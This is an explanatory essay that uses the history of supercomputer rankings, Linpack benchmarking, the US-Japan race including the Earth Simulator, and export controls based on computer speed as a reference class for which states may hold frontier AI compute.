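# The history of national supercomputer leadership as a guide to state-backed frontier AI compute

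## What supercomputer rankings measure and what they can say about AI compute

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers connected by a fast network that lets them all work on one problem at the same time. Scientists use supercomputers to forecast the weather, model nuclear weapons and simulate how atoms interact. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) recounts that for decades these machines belonged mostly to national laboratories and universities. Engineers measure their speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

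The TOP500, started by a few computer scientists in Germany and the United States, has ranked the 500 fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. It began as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). First place has moved among the United States, Japan and China, and machines in several other countries have ranked not far behind.

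AI companies now train and run their models in data centres that resemble supercomputers, with many chips, a fast network and heavy electricity use. If several states have always kept machines near the top in supercomputing, several might also be expected to hold frontier AI compute, meaning the capacity needed to train and run the most capable AI models of the day. The supercomputer record is long and public, but it measures performance on one calculation, in a number format that AI seldom uses, and covers only machines whose owners chose to enter them.

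### How Linpack produces a score

The ranking uses Linpack, now in a version called High Performance Linpack (HPL), which times how long a computer takes to solve a very large system of linear equations. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee and a co-founder of the TOP500, introduced it. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the benchmark as "in some sense, an accident". It started in 1979 as an appendix to a software manual, which listed timings for 23 computers so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take.

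The task is to find x in the equation Ax = b, where A is a matrix (a square table) of n × n random numbers and b is a column of n known ones. The computer first factorises A into two triangular matrices, L and U, after which the unknowns fall out one at a time. This takes about (2/3)n³ additions and multiplications. If the run lasts t seconds, the score, which the list gives as Rmax, is

Rmax ≈ (2/3)n³ / t

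Owners choose n, and they usually make it large enough to fill most of the memory because larger problems keep the processors busier. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives n as 37,647,359 for LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that took first place in June 2026. The matrix has about 1.4 × 10^15 entries and occupies about 11 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). Solving the equations takes 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or about four and a half hours at LineShine's recorded speed.

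The arithmetic has to be in double precision, meaning each number occupies 64 bits and carries about 16 significant decimal digits, compared with about three in the usual 16-bit format. A simulation may run millions of steps, each starting from the rounded result of the one before, so small errors can grow. Training an AI model tolerates much lower precision, and chips process shorter numbers far faster.

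TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* rules out solving the equations in lower precision and correcting the answer afterwards. It also rules out Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations. The benchmark's formula credits every run on n equations with the full (2/3)n³ operations, so a machine using Strassen's method would get credit for operations it hadn't performed.

The list also gives each computer's theoretical peak, Rpeak, beside its measured score. Rpeak is calculated by multiplying the number of operations a processor can complete per clock cycle by the clock rate and the number of processors. It is an upper limit, which TOP500 likens to a "speed of light" for that computer. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s out of a theoretical 2.736, or 80%. The gap arises mainly because processors spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

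TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists the second-place machine, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, at 1.809 exaflop/s, or 64% of its theoretical peak of 2.821 exaflop/s. That peak is higher than the first-place machine's, so a ranking by theoretical peak would have put El Capitan first. Both machines' results still stood in November 2026, when TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten.

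### Why other benchmarks give another order

One of the sharper criticisms of Linpack was co-written by its inventor, Jack Dongarra. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) wrote that a machine's Linpack rank predicted its performance on real scientific programs well in the early 1990s, but no longer did. In Linpack, every entry of the matrix enters the calculation, and the processor uses each number it fetches from memory many times. Many simulations instead use sparse matrices, in which nearly all entries are zero. The processor then fetches numbers from irregular places in memory and uses each only briefly, so memory speed limits performance.

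The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ranked first in November 2012. Its graphics chips did all the arithmetic in the Linpack run, but scientific programs newly moved to Titan typically ran only on its ordinary processors at first and handed work to the graphics chips later, piece by piece.

Dongarra and Heroux proposed a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), which solves a sparse system of linear equations by repeatedly improving a guess. The HPCG project presents it as a complement to Linpack, not a replacement. Machines score far lower on HPCG than on Linpack. LineShine leads with 22.00 petaflop/s, 1% of its Linpack score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, ranks ninth on Linpack but third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) with 16.00 petaflop/s, close to 4% of its Linpack score.

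HPL-MxP, where MxP stands for mixed precision, is closer to AI computing than Linpack is. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) explains that the computer does the long factorisation in low-precision numbers, typically 16-bit, to get a rough answer. It then calculates the error in double precision, corrects the answer, and repeats until the result is as accurate as Linpack requires. The score is a nominal speed, calculated by dividing Linpack's operation count by the total time. It equals the speed that a machine working entirely in double precision would need to finish in the same time. El Capitan leads the HPL-MxP ranking by a wide margin, and LineShine, which has no separate low-precision accelerators, is fourth behind three American machines.

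| June 2026, in exaflop/s | LineShine | El Capitan | LineShine relative to El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack (double precision, dense matrix) | 2.198 | 1.809 | 1.22 |
| HPCG (double precision, sparse matrix) | 0.0220 | 0.0174 | 1.26 |
| HPL-MxP (mixed precision, dense matrix) | 7.92 | 16.7 | 0.47 |

The technical note *HPL MxP* argues that the score in the bottom row mostly reflects how fast the chips multiply low-precision numbers, because factorisation takes nearly all the time in a very large run. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the score, and after 8-bit entries began to appear in late 2025, the rules changed to require at least 16. This dependence on low-precision speed is a serious defect for a physicist but much less of a problem for someone estimating AI capacity, because multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers is most of what AI chips do. However, a training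 run also depends on memory and network in ways that a single factorisation does not reproduce.

Linpack is a poor proxy for AI speed and is probably getting worse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Fugaku with Eagle, a Microsoft cloud system built on Nvidia's H100 chips. Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, but its theoretical speed at the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI is nearly seven times Fugaku's. Chip makers are deliberately widening this gap. Dongarra and Luszczek note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are slower in double precision than the Hopper generation they replaced.

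### The machines that nobody enters

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary. The best-known refusal came from Blue Waters, a machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Kramer, its deputy project director, announced in *Top problems with the TOP500* (2012) that it would not submit "this fall or any other time". He complained that chasing rank distorts what centres buy. For the same money, he wrote, Blue Waters could have had three to four times its peak speed by using only graphics-chip nodes and skimping on memory and storage. That would almost certainly have put it first for a good while, but many science teams would have struggled to use it.

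Data Center Knowledge estimated in *Blue Waters Supercomputer Debuts At 11.6 Petaflops* that the machine as built would have ranked third in November 2012. But 11.6 petaflop/s was its theoretical peak, and a measured score would have been lower.

Kramer also argued that a site's rank depends more on its funding than on anything else. He meant this as a criticism, but it makes the list more useful to anyone asking what states will do about AI, because a ranking that tracks funding is a fair record of which governments chose to pay.

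China is a larger gap in the TOP500 list. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* names two Chinese machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, that specialists believe reached exascale (a sustained exaflop/s in double precision). Both came to light through papers submitted for a supercomputing prize, and neither appeared on the list. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they had no permission to submit to the list.

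A few companies take part in the ranking. Eagle is seventh, and the Italian energy company Eni has two machines in the top ten. Most operators of large AI data centres stay out, and Pilz and colleagues give commercial reasons. A Linpack run ties up engineers and hardware that could be earning money, and competitors can learn from a published score how much capacity a company has.

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered. Eagle's Linpack result allows a rough check, since its 14,400 H100 chips deliver 0.561 exaflop/s, or about 39 trillion FLOP/s each. Pilz and colleagues counted 200,000 chips of the same generation in March 2025 at Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI. At Eagle's rate per chip, Colossus would score around 7.8 exaflop/s,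 three and a half times LineShine's result, before any loss from linking so many more chips. Goodrich's claim requires five systems faster than LineShine, and this estimate supports only one. Data centres full of Blackwell chips would do less well on Linpack than their size suggests.

### Reasoning from a reference class

Reference-class forecasting starts from the outcomes of similar past cases. To estimate the cost of a new railway, a forecaster looks at how far the costs of finished railways overran their estimates, takes that spread as a starting point, and then adjusts for whatever makes the new railway unusual. The method is useful because planners tend to be optimistic about their own projects. Its weakness is that the forecast depends on which class is chosen. Frontier AI compute could be grouped with supercomputers, nuclear weapons, large passenger jets or the most advanced chip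 factories, and the number of countries that have each of these differs.

Supercomputers are a reasonable comparison for AI compute because they use similar hardware and have more than thirty years of dated, comparable figures. One weakness of the comparison is that governments pay for most of the leading supercomputers, while companies pay for most AI data centres. The record also contains fewer independent observations than the TOP500's 68 published lists, because a machine stays on the lists for years, and two successive lists with the same top ten amount to little more than one observation.

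### What to count

The number of countries that "several states" covers depends on whether we count those that host the machines or those that design their processors. The top ten of June 2026 were in six countries: China, the United States, Germany, Italy, Japan and Switzerland. Only three of these had designed the main processors. Eight of the ten machines run on chips from the American companies AMD, Intel and Nvidia, while LineShine has a Chinese processor and Fugaku a Japanese one from Fujitsu. Both of those processors use an instruction set from Arm, a British company. Germany hosts an exascale machine, but it uses Nvidia's chips, so Germany needs the US government to keep allowing their sale.

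The TOP500 does not record a third total, the number of separate organisations that train frontier AI models. A map of data centres would not show it either because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, customers can rent computing capacity from another country. A state might host an enormous site used entirely by a foreign company, and a state with three rival developers would still count as one nation. Counting nations helps assess the risk that a single government will control advanced AI, but assessing the risk that a single company will pull away from the rest requires counting developers. The supercomputer record provides direct evidence about hosting and fairly good evidence about chip design, but little about developers, since a national computing centre typically shares its machine among many research groups with unrelated projects.

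Counting hosts also requires separating machines near the top from those that are merely large. From here on, a near-frontier machine is a listed machine with at least one tenth of the Linpack score of the first-placed machine on the same list. This threshold is a judgement, and Pilz and colleagues set a much looser one, 1% of the leader's performance, for their dataset of AI data centres.

Over the list's first 25 years, the top score doubled about every 14 months, so a machine with one tenth of that score was just under four years behind. The top score has since grown more slowly, so the same fraction now means a longer lag. The leading AI data centres doubled in speed every nine months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a data centre with one tenth of the leading speed is two and a half years behind.

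Unlisted machines affect this measure mainly through the leader's score. Another big machine in a country that already has one above the line adds no new country, but a higher top score raises the line itself. With LineShine in first place, the line is 220 petaflop/s. If Colossus had entered and scored as estimated above, the line would be 780 petaflop/s, and fewer machines would clear it.

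## The United States and Japan trade the lead, 1976–2008

Two American companies, Control Data and Cray Research, dominated the world supercomputer market through the 1970s and much of the 1980s, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005). The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that their best customer was the US government. In 1976, Cray shipped its first machine, the Cray-1, to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

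The Cray-1 got its speed from vector processing. Scientific programs often do the same thing to every number in a long list, or vector. To add two lists, an ordinary processor of the time read an instruction, fetched one number from each list, added them, stored the sum and started again with the next pair. A single Cray-1 instruction could add up to 64 pairs. The machine loaded the numbers into vector registers, small fast stores beside the arithmetic unit, and then fed them through a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. Each addition took six steps of one clock tick each, and as soon as one pair left the first step, the next pair entered it. Without this overlap, 64 additions would take 6 × 64 = 384 ticks. With the pipeline, the first sum came out after six ticks and another followed every tick, so all 64 additions took 6 + 63 = 69 ticks.

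The machine ran at 80 million clock cycles a second and could do one addition and one multiplication in each cycle. Its peak speed was therefore 160 megaflop/s (160 million FLOP/s), the figure listed in the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History*, from Japan's computing society.

### Japan enters the market

Fujitsu built a vector prototype in 1977 and installed it at Japan's state atomic energy and aerospace laboratories, according to Netlib's *Fujitsu's VP Series*. In 1981 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a national supercomputer project, in which Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC shared the task of assembling a machine of 10 gigaflop/s (10^10 FLOP/s). All three announced commercial vector machines before the project ended, Fujitsu and Hitachi in the summer of 1982 and NEC in April 1983, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's timeline. NEC's SX-2 had a peak of 1.3 gigaflop/s,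 eight times that of the Cray-1, though Cray was selling faster models by then. All three makers kept Cray's vector registers and put several pipelines side by side in each processor. Over about ten years they installed some 300 systems in Japan.

Washington responded by pressing Japan in trade negotiations to let public bodies buy American machines, which mattered because governments were the main buyers in both countries. Meanwhile, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on a Strategic Computing Initiative that also covered artificial intelligence and electronics. Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers for logical reasoning, had prompted the initiative, but in the end it threatened American companies very little.

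DARPA spent its supercomputing money on massively parallel machines, in which hundreds or thousands of processors each work on part of the problem. Many engineers doubted this would work because of Amdahl's law. If one hundredth of a program has to run step by step, even an unlimited number of processors can make it at most 100 times faster. The machines appealed on price because they could use microprocessors, which manufacturers sold by the million for ordinary computers and whose cost fell much faster than that of custom vector chips.

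Most of the start-ups that DARPA supported went bankrupt or were bought, and critics have called the programme a failure that damaged the market. The National Research Council's committee was more positive, judging that the parallel designs moved competition away from vector machines, where Japan had caught up, to an area where American companies had the advantage.

### The NCAR sale

The trade dispute came to a head on 17 May 1996, when the organisation that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado chose NEC to supply a vector supercomputer for weather and climate modelling. Dumler, a critic of American trade law, describes this as the first time a federally funded agency had decided to buy a foreign supercomputer. NEC's American subsidiary had beaten Fujitsu and Cray to a five-year lease worth $35 million.

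Cray filed an anti-dumping petition in July. Dumping means selling abroad below "fair value", which officials usually base on the seller's home price or its production costs. Cray claimed that NEC was losing about $122 million on the deal. According to Tech Monitor's *Cray's Anti-Dumping Case Takes a Knock*, NCAR's computing director told the trade commission that the centre had chosen NEC for performance, not price.

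American law requires two findings before antidumping duties apply. The Commerce Department determines how far the import's price falls below fair value, and the International Trade Commission decides whether the imports injure an American industry or threaten to. Commerce calculated margins of 454% for NEC, 173.08% for Fujitsu and 313.54% for any other company, which was the average of the first two (Federal Register, 1997). At NEC's rate, a machine valued at $10 million would have cost its American buyer about $55 million. Messerlin, in *Antidumping in Supercomputers or Supercomputing in Antidumping*, calls the 454% rate the highest duty in the history of American antidumping law.

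The rates are weak evidence of how cheaply the Japanese companies were selling. Fujitsu stopped answering the Commerce Department's questions partway through, so officials estimated its rate from the other facts they had. The commission found a threat of injury but no present injury.

Congress had already blocked the NCAR purchase in 1996, according to the briefing paper in the House Committee on Science's *Supercomputing* (2003), and the duties shut Japanese vector machines out of the rest of the American market. The Commerce Department revoked the duties in May 2001 at Cray's request, according to *Commerce Revokes Antidumping Order on Japanese Supercomputers* (La Rocque and Odessey, 2001). By then Cray had agreed to sell NEC's machines in North America. The National Research Council's committee later concluded that import restrictions had not helped the American industry. The restrictions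 narrowed the choice of machines for climate scientists, whose programs ran unusually well on vector machines.

### Who held first place, and why

While this dispute ran, the two countries were passing first place on the new TOP500 list back and forth.

| First on the lists of | Machine and maker | Home | Linpack, gigaflop/s | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5, Thinking Machines | Los Alamos, US | 60 | Weapons research and general science |
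| November 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel, Fujitsu | National Aerospace Laboratory, Japan | 124 | Airflow around aircraft |
| June 1994 | Paragon, Intel | Sandia, US | 143 | Weapons research and engineering |
| November 1994 to November 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel, enlarged | National Aerospace Laboratory, Japan | 170 | Airflow around aircraft |
| June 1996 | SR2201, Hitachi | University of Tokyo | 220 | Shared university research |
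| November 1996 | CP-PACS, Hitachi | University of Tsukuba, Japan | 368 | Particle physics |
| June 1997 to June 2000 | ASCI Red, Intel | Sandia, US | 1,068, later 2,379 | Nuclear weapons |
| November 2000 to November 2001 | ASCI White, IBM | Lawrence Livermore, US | 4,938, later 7,226 | Nuclear weapons |
| June 2002 to June 2004 | Earth Simulator, NEC | Yokohama, Japan | 35,860 | Climate and earthquakes |
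| November 2004 to November 2007 | Blue Gene/L, IBM | Lawrence Livermore, US | 70,720, later 478,200 | Nuclear weapons |

Governments paid for every machine in the table. The American machines were all in the Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories, and DARPA had helped fund the designs of the CM-5 and the Paragon. Japan funded its machines through the aerospace laboratory, the education ministry's budget for national universities and, for the Earth Simulator, several research agencies. The two governments were therefore buying for different users, and the lead could pass from one country to the other just because one laboratory was due for a new machine before another.

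The race between the United States and Japan was closer in the early 1990s than the table suggests. Dongarra's 2002 slides, *It's a Sign, Not a Race*, list the fastest Linpack run of each year. For both 1994 and 1995, that was a run at 281 gigaflop/s on a Paragon with 6,768 processors. The TOP500 lists of November 1994 and 1995 instead rank Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel first, at 170 gigaflop/s.

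### Why the end of nuclear testing paid for supercomputers

ASCI Red was the first computer to pass one teraflop/s (10^12 FLOP/s) on Linpack, and it began five years of unbroken American leadership. ASCI Red and ASCI White are named after the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Energy Department started in 1995 because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons.

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992 and in 1996 signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, though the Senate never ratified it. While testing continued, designers could settle a doubt about a warhead by exploding one under the Nevada desert. Their computer programs could be fairly crude because the designers adjusted the uncertain quantities until the calculation matched the measured explosion. Without tests, the laboratories had to assure the president every year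 that warheads designed decades earlier would still work, even as the explosives, plastics and metals inside them aged. The Department of Energy called this task stockpile stewardship.

Ageing also makes the calculation larger. A new warhead is nearly symmetrical, so a two-dimensional slice represents it well, but a crack or patch of corrosion sits on one side and has to be modelled in three dimensions. With 1,000 cells in each direction, a slice has a million cells and the full volume has a billion. Replacing the old adjusted quantities with more detailed physics adds further computation.

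ASCI's planners wanted 100 teraflop/s by 2004, roughly 600 times the speed of the leading machine in 1995. To get there in time, they bought machines built from commercial processors. ASCI Red used more than 9,000 of Intel's Pentium Pro chips, the same kind used in office computers. Horst Simon, who ran the Energy Department's main civilian supercomputing centre, thought this the right choice for 1995, but he explained in *Facts and Wishful Thinking about the Future of Supercomputing* (2002) that it was less suitable for his own users. Their programs typically ran at about 7% of the theoretical peak of his centre's IBM machine, which had much the same design as ASCI White.

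### The Earth Simulator

Japan's government decided in 1997 to build the Earth Simulator, a supercomputer for studying the planet. Tetsuya Sato, the director of the centre that ran it, told an audience in Washington that the decision was largely a response to the Kyoto Protocol, the greenhouse gas agreement being negotiated that year (Nance 2002, *Success Of Japan's Earth Simulator To Spur Big Changes*). Japan's space agency, atomic energy institute and marine science centre developed the machine together, and NEC completed it in Yokohama in February 2002.

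The Japanese designers had compared the two kinds of processor on an American climate model. Parallel machines built from microprocessors ran it at 1% to 7% of their theoretical peak, and parallel vector machines ran it at about 30%. The designers therefore chose vector processors and arranged 5,120 of them in 640 groups of eight. Each processor could do 8 gigaflop/s, for a total peak of 41 teraflop/s. A single very large switch connected every group directly to every other, so data never had to pass through intermediate groups.

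The Earth Simulator solved a system of 1,041,216 equations in 5.8 hours on the Linpack benchmark. It scored 35.86 teraflop/s, which was 87.5% of its theoretical peak and about five times ASCI White's 7.23. Dongarra calculated that it was faster than the next twelve machines on the June 2002 list combined and supplied about a sixth of the total performance of all 500.

A machine needed 3.6 teraflop/s to be near the frontier on that list, and the only others to reach it were ASCI White, a machine in Pittsburgh and one at the French atomic energy commission. Simon's machine in California, which had ranked third in the world in November 2001, now fell short at 3.05 teraflop/s. A single government purchase had cut the number of countries near the frontier to three.

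The lead was larger still in climate modelling, which the machine was built to do. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells. Narrowing the cells from 30 kilometres to 10 produces nine times as many columns of air and requires time steps about three times shorter, so the calculation grows roughly 27-fold. With 10-kilometre cells, a model begins to register local events such as thunderstorms. The Earth Simulator ran a global model of this kind at 26.58 teraflop/s, about 65% of its peak. An earlier run on half the machine had reached 14.5 teraflop/s, about 40 times the best American climate result, which Simon put at 0.36 teraflop/s.

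The best single figure for the cost is about $500 million. It comes from the National Research Council's committee, which first had $350 million and then corrected it, and whose members had visited both the machine and the ministry that funded it. Dongarra gave a range of $250 million to $500 million for the contents of the building. The House Committee on Science's staff and MIT Technology Review's *Supercomputing Resurrected* (2003) both gave "at least $350 million", and Nance gave $400 million. The estimates probably differ because the writers counted different things (the hardware alone, or also its development and the building) and used different exchange rates.

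ASCI White had cost about $110 million. If the Earth Simulator cost $500 million, both machines cost around $14 million or $15 million per teraflop/s of Linpack speed. Japan got a faster machine by spending nearly five times as much on one computer, and the vector design let scientists use far more of that speed. The Earth Simulator was also expensive to run. It drew about 7 megawatts, compared with 1.2 for ASCI White, and Dongarra estimated the electricity at $6 million a year.

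### "Computenik"

Dongarra gave the American reaction its name when he told the New York Times in April 2002, "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands." The remark, which the National Research Council later reprinted, alluded to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957 into spending heavily on science and space.

Two weeks later Raymond Orbach, the head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, asked his computing advisers for a quick response. About three dozen people, listed in *Earth Simulator Rapid Response* (Corones, 2002), met near Washington on 15 and 16 May. Nearly all came from the government agencies and laboratories that would spend any new money.

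Their conclusions went into a report by the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2002). The advisers accepted that the machine had an advantage on real scientific programs, and put it at 50-fold for climate. Americans could use the machine only by travelling to Japan and working with Japanese scientists. The advisers also warned that talented young people would not join a "second class science enterprise", but offered no evidence that rankings affect careers.

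In the same report, the advisers wrote that the machine was "not a surprise", since Japan had planned it openly for years. No technical barrier prevented American companies from matching it. The Office of Science already had a detailed plan for expanding its computing, drawn up under tight budgets, but it lacked the money. The advisers asked for about $150 million more a year.

IBM believed the United States could catch up whenever it chose to pay. One of its executives said the company could build such a machine "in a heartbeat" and for much less. Simon's centre checked the claim for climate models and disagreed. It expected a system of 512 IBM servers to struggle to sustain 5 teraflop/s. It thought sustaining 20 or more would take either "miracles" of tuning or a much larger system costing $200 million or more, and the country would still be in second place. The two sides were using different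 measures of performance. More processors would have been enough to match the Linpack score, but matching the climate results required faster memory and networks than American makers were then selling.

In October Dongarra spoke to the same advisory committee. Although he had called the Earth Simulator a "Computenik", his slides argued that it was a sign of neglect at home and that treating it as a race would lead to the wrong purchases. He wanted a ten-year plan covering several generations of machines, with money for software and mathematics as well as hardware. He also asked whether officials had just relabelled an existing programme, Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC), as the response to the Earth Simulator. SciDAC was getting about $60 million a year, though its planners had originally called for $250 million.

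At the House Committee on Science's hearing in July 2003, its chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said "We are not at a point of crisis" and pointed out that Americans still made and used most of the world's supercomputers. He also recalled a 1983 hearing at which the Nobel laureate Kenneth Wilson told Congress that graduate students in Britain, Japan and Germany had better access to computers than he did. That comparison with foreign rivals helped make the case for the supercomputing centres that the National Science Foundation set up in 1985.

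The longest official study was *Getting Up to Speed*, which the Energy Department commissioned and the Senate then widened to cover the weapons programme. Its committee, which included Dongarra, called the Earth Simulator a wake-up call but was not much troubled by the ranking. American companies had made 94% of the technical computing systems that sold for over $1 million in 2003, and the committee believed the United States could have built an equally capable machine with a similar investment. Its members were more worried that custom processors could not survive without government support, even in Japan, where two of the three makers had already stopped producing them and the government seemed less willing to subsidise another such machine. The committee recommended long-term funding for several American suppliers, including about $140 million a year for research projects that build and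 test new designs.

### The money and machines that followed

The largest contract came first, in November 2002, when the Energy Department's weapons agency awarded IBM $267 million over three years for two machines, ASCI Purple and Blue Gene/L. DARPA gave five American companies $3 million each to study new designs, and in July 2003 chose Cray, IBM and Sun Microsystems to continue. Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed to test Cray's new vector machine, the X1. In May 2004 the Energy Department picked Oak Ridge as the site of a much larger civilian computer, with $25 million for the first year. That November President George W. Bush signed a law authorising a civilian supercomputing programme at the department.

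Blue Gene/L took first place in November 2004, at 70.72 teraflop/s. IBM departed from the Japanese design by using tens of thousands of slow, cheap processors, which gave off so little heat that engineers could pack them tightly. The plan Simon showed in August 2002 called for 65,536 nodes with a peak of 180 teraflop/s, drawing 1.2 megawatts, about a sixth of the Earth Simulator's power. The winning machine was only a quarter of the planned size and still stood in an IBM plant in Minnesota. A NASA computer came second, and the Earth Simulator dropped to third. Blue Gene/L moved to Livermore, grew, and stayed first until June 2008, when another American machine built for weapons work replaced it.

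### Did losing first place cause the spending?

Blue Gene/L, the machine that regained the lead for the United States, was probably not a response to Japan's Earth Simulator. IBM and Livermore announced their partnership on it in November 2001, five months before the Earth Simulator's Linpack score became public. ASCI had been working towards 100 teraflop/s since the mid-1990s, and in May 2002 the Energy Department's advisers noted that ASCI already planned to match the Earth Simulator's peak speed in 2004. Even if Japan had built nothing, an American weapons laboratory would very probably have owned the fastest computer in the world in late 2004.

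Other supposed responses to the Earth Simulator also started earlier. MIT Technology Review described DARPA's grants as a reaction to it, but the advisers' report of 31 May 2002 refers to the programme as already under way. A Pentagon advisory board had recommended in 2000 that the Defense Department continue subsidising Cray's development work.

The evidence that the Earth Simulator affected American funding is stronger for civilian programmes, where the sums were smaller. For 2004 the administration requested only about $6 million more than the year before for the Office of Science's computing programme. A House subcommittee then added $40 million, bringing the proposed total to $213.5 million. The combined increase of about $46 million was less than a third of what the advisers had asked for, but most of it came from legislators who had spent a year hearing about Japan. The Oak Ridge project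 and the 2004 law followed the same debate. Both drew on plans that officials had already written, so the Earth Simulator probably affected the timing of their funding more than their content.

Even there, alarm about Japan was only one of the arguments for funding. Scientists wanted the machines for their own work, and the Office of Science had been complaining about its budget before 2002. By a fair estimate, losing first place accounted for tens of millions of dollars a year in spending, while the need to maintain nuclear weapons without testing them accounted for hundreds of millions and would have done so whichever country led the list.

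## Export controls set by computer speed, 1949–2006

While the U.S. government was keeping Japanese supercomputers out of the American market, it also worked with Japan to keep both countries' machines away from potential enemies. The United States had restricted exports of technology with both civilian and military uses since the 1940s. In 1949, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc.

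### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

Until the mid-1980s, an American company needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country, and its chances depended on the political climate. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, recounts that Control Data sold several large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries under President Ford. Presidents Carter and Reagan cancelled a number of high-end sales over human rights and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

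The fastest Soviet machine to go into series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, ran at 94 megaflop/s. The Cray-1 had peaked at 160 about a decade earlier. Goodman and colleagues found few cases of communist countries secretly obtaining Western supercomputers, and judged that the controls had worked remarkably well. But the controls explain only part of the gap, because the Soviet Union also had a weak chip industry.

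The Commerce Department lifted controls on personal computers first. Factories around the world were making millions of them, and in January 1985 the department freed models such as the IBM PC-XT for export. Once Japanese companies were also making the fastest computers, the United States could no longer control their supply alone. In 1984 the two governments agreed to jointly regulate exports of the ten or so fastest models, and they added new ones that exceeded 100 megaflop/s. They did not publish the terms, and American manufacturers suspected that Japanese companies were getting easier treatment.

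An export licence could come with safeguards on how the buyer ran the machine, such as 24-hour surveillance, software that kept records for auditors, and limits on who could use the computer. From the early 1990s, their strictness depended on the buyer's country. Sales between the United States and Japan needed no safeguards, Britain and France faced minimal ones, and South Korea and Sweden had to supply a safeguards plan. Riskier buyers also needed a certificate from their own government, and officials would generally refuse licences for a country such as Iran.

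Safeguards on exported computers were hard to enforce. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that American inspectors checked whether a computer was still where the seller had sent it, but not what it was calculating. Officials at the nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily hide what a computer was calculating. China did not allow inspections until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

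### From a list of machines to a speed limit

In 1991 the United States and Japan stopped defining supercomputers by a list of named machines and began counting any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more as one. MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second, the unit of composite theoretical performance, a measure CoCom had adopted the year before.

*Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, sets out a three-step calculation that did not require running a program. The exporter first worked out how fast each processor could do arithmetic on whole and fractional numbers, then adjusted that rate for the length of the numbers, and finally combined the processors' rates into one figure for the whole machine, in MTOPS. For scientific machines, one MTOPS was roughly equal to one megaflop/s.

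Fixed speed limits soon became outdated. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete in the same year the 195 MTOPS limit appeared. By early 1993, the rules treated makers of desktop workstations as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration, which also wanted to increase exports, asked Japan to accept a limit of 2,000 MTOPS and settled for 1,500 in February 1994, the year CoCom ended.

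The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted every country into one of four tiers:

- Tier 1 included Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, which could buy computers of any speed without an individual licence.
- Tier 2 included South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America.
- Tier 3 included China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the Middle East, with a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones.
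- Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, to which the government continued to deny computer technology.

From July 1999 the government reviewed the limits every six months. The Bureau of Export Administration (1999) doubled the Tier 2 limit that August, and its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* raised the limit again the following March. The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, of the fastest computer an American company could sell without an individual licence.

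| Date of rule | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August) |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

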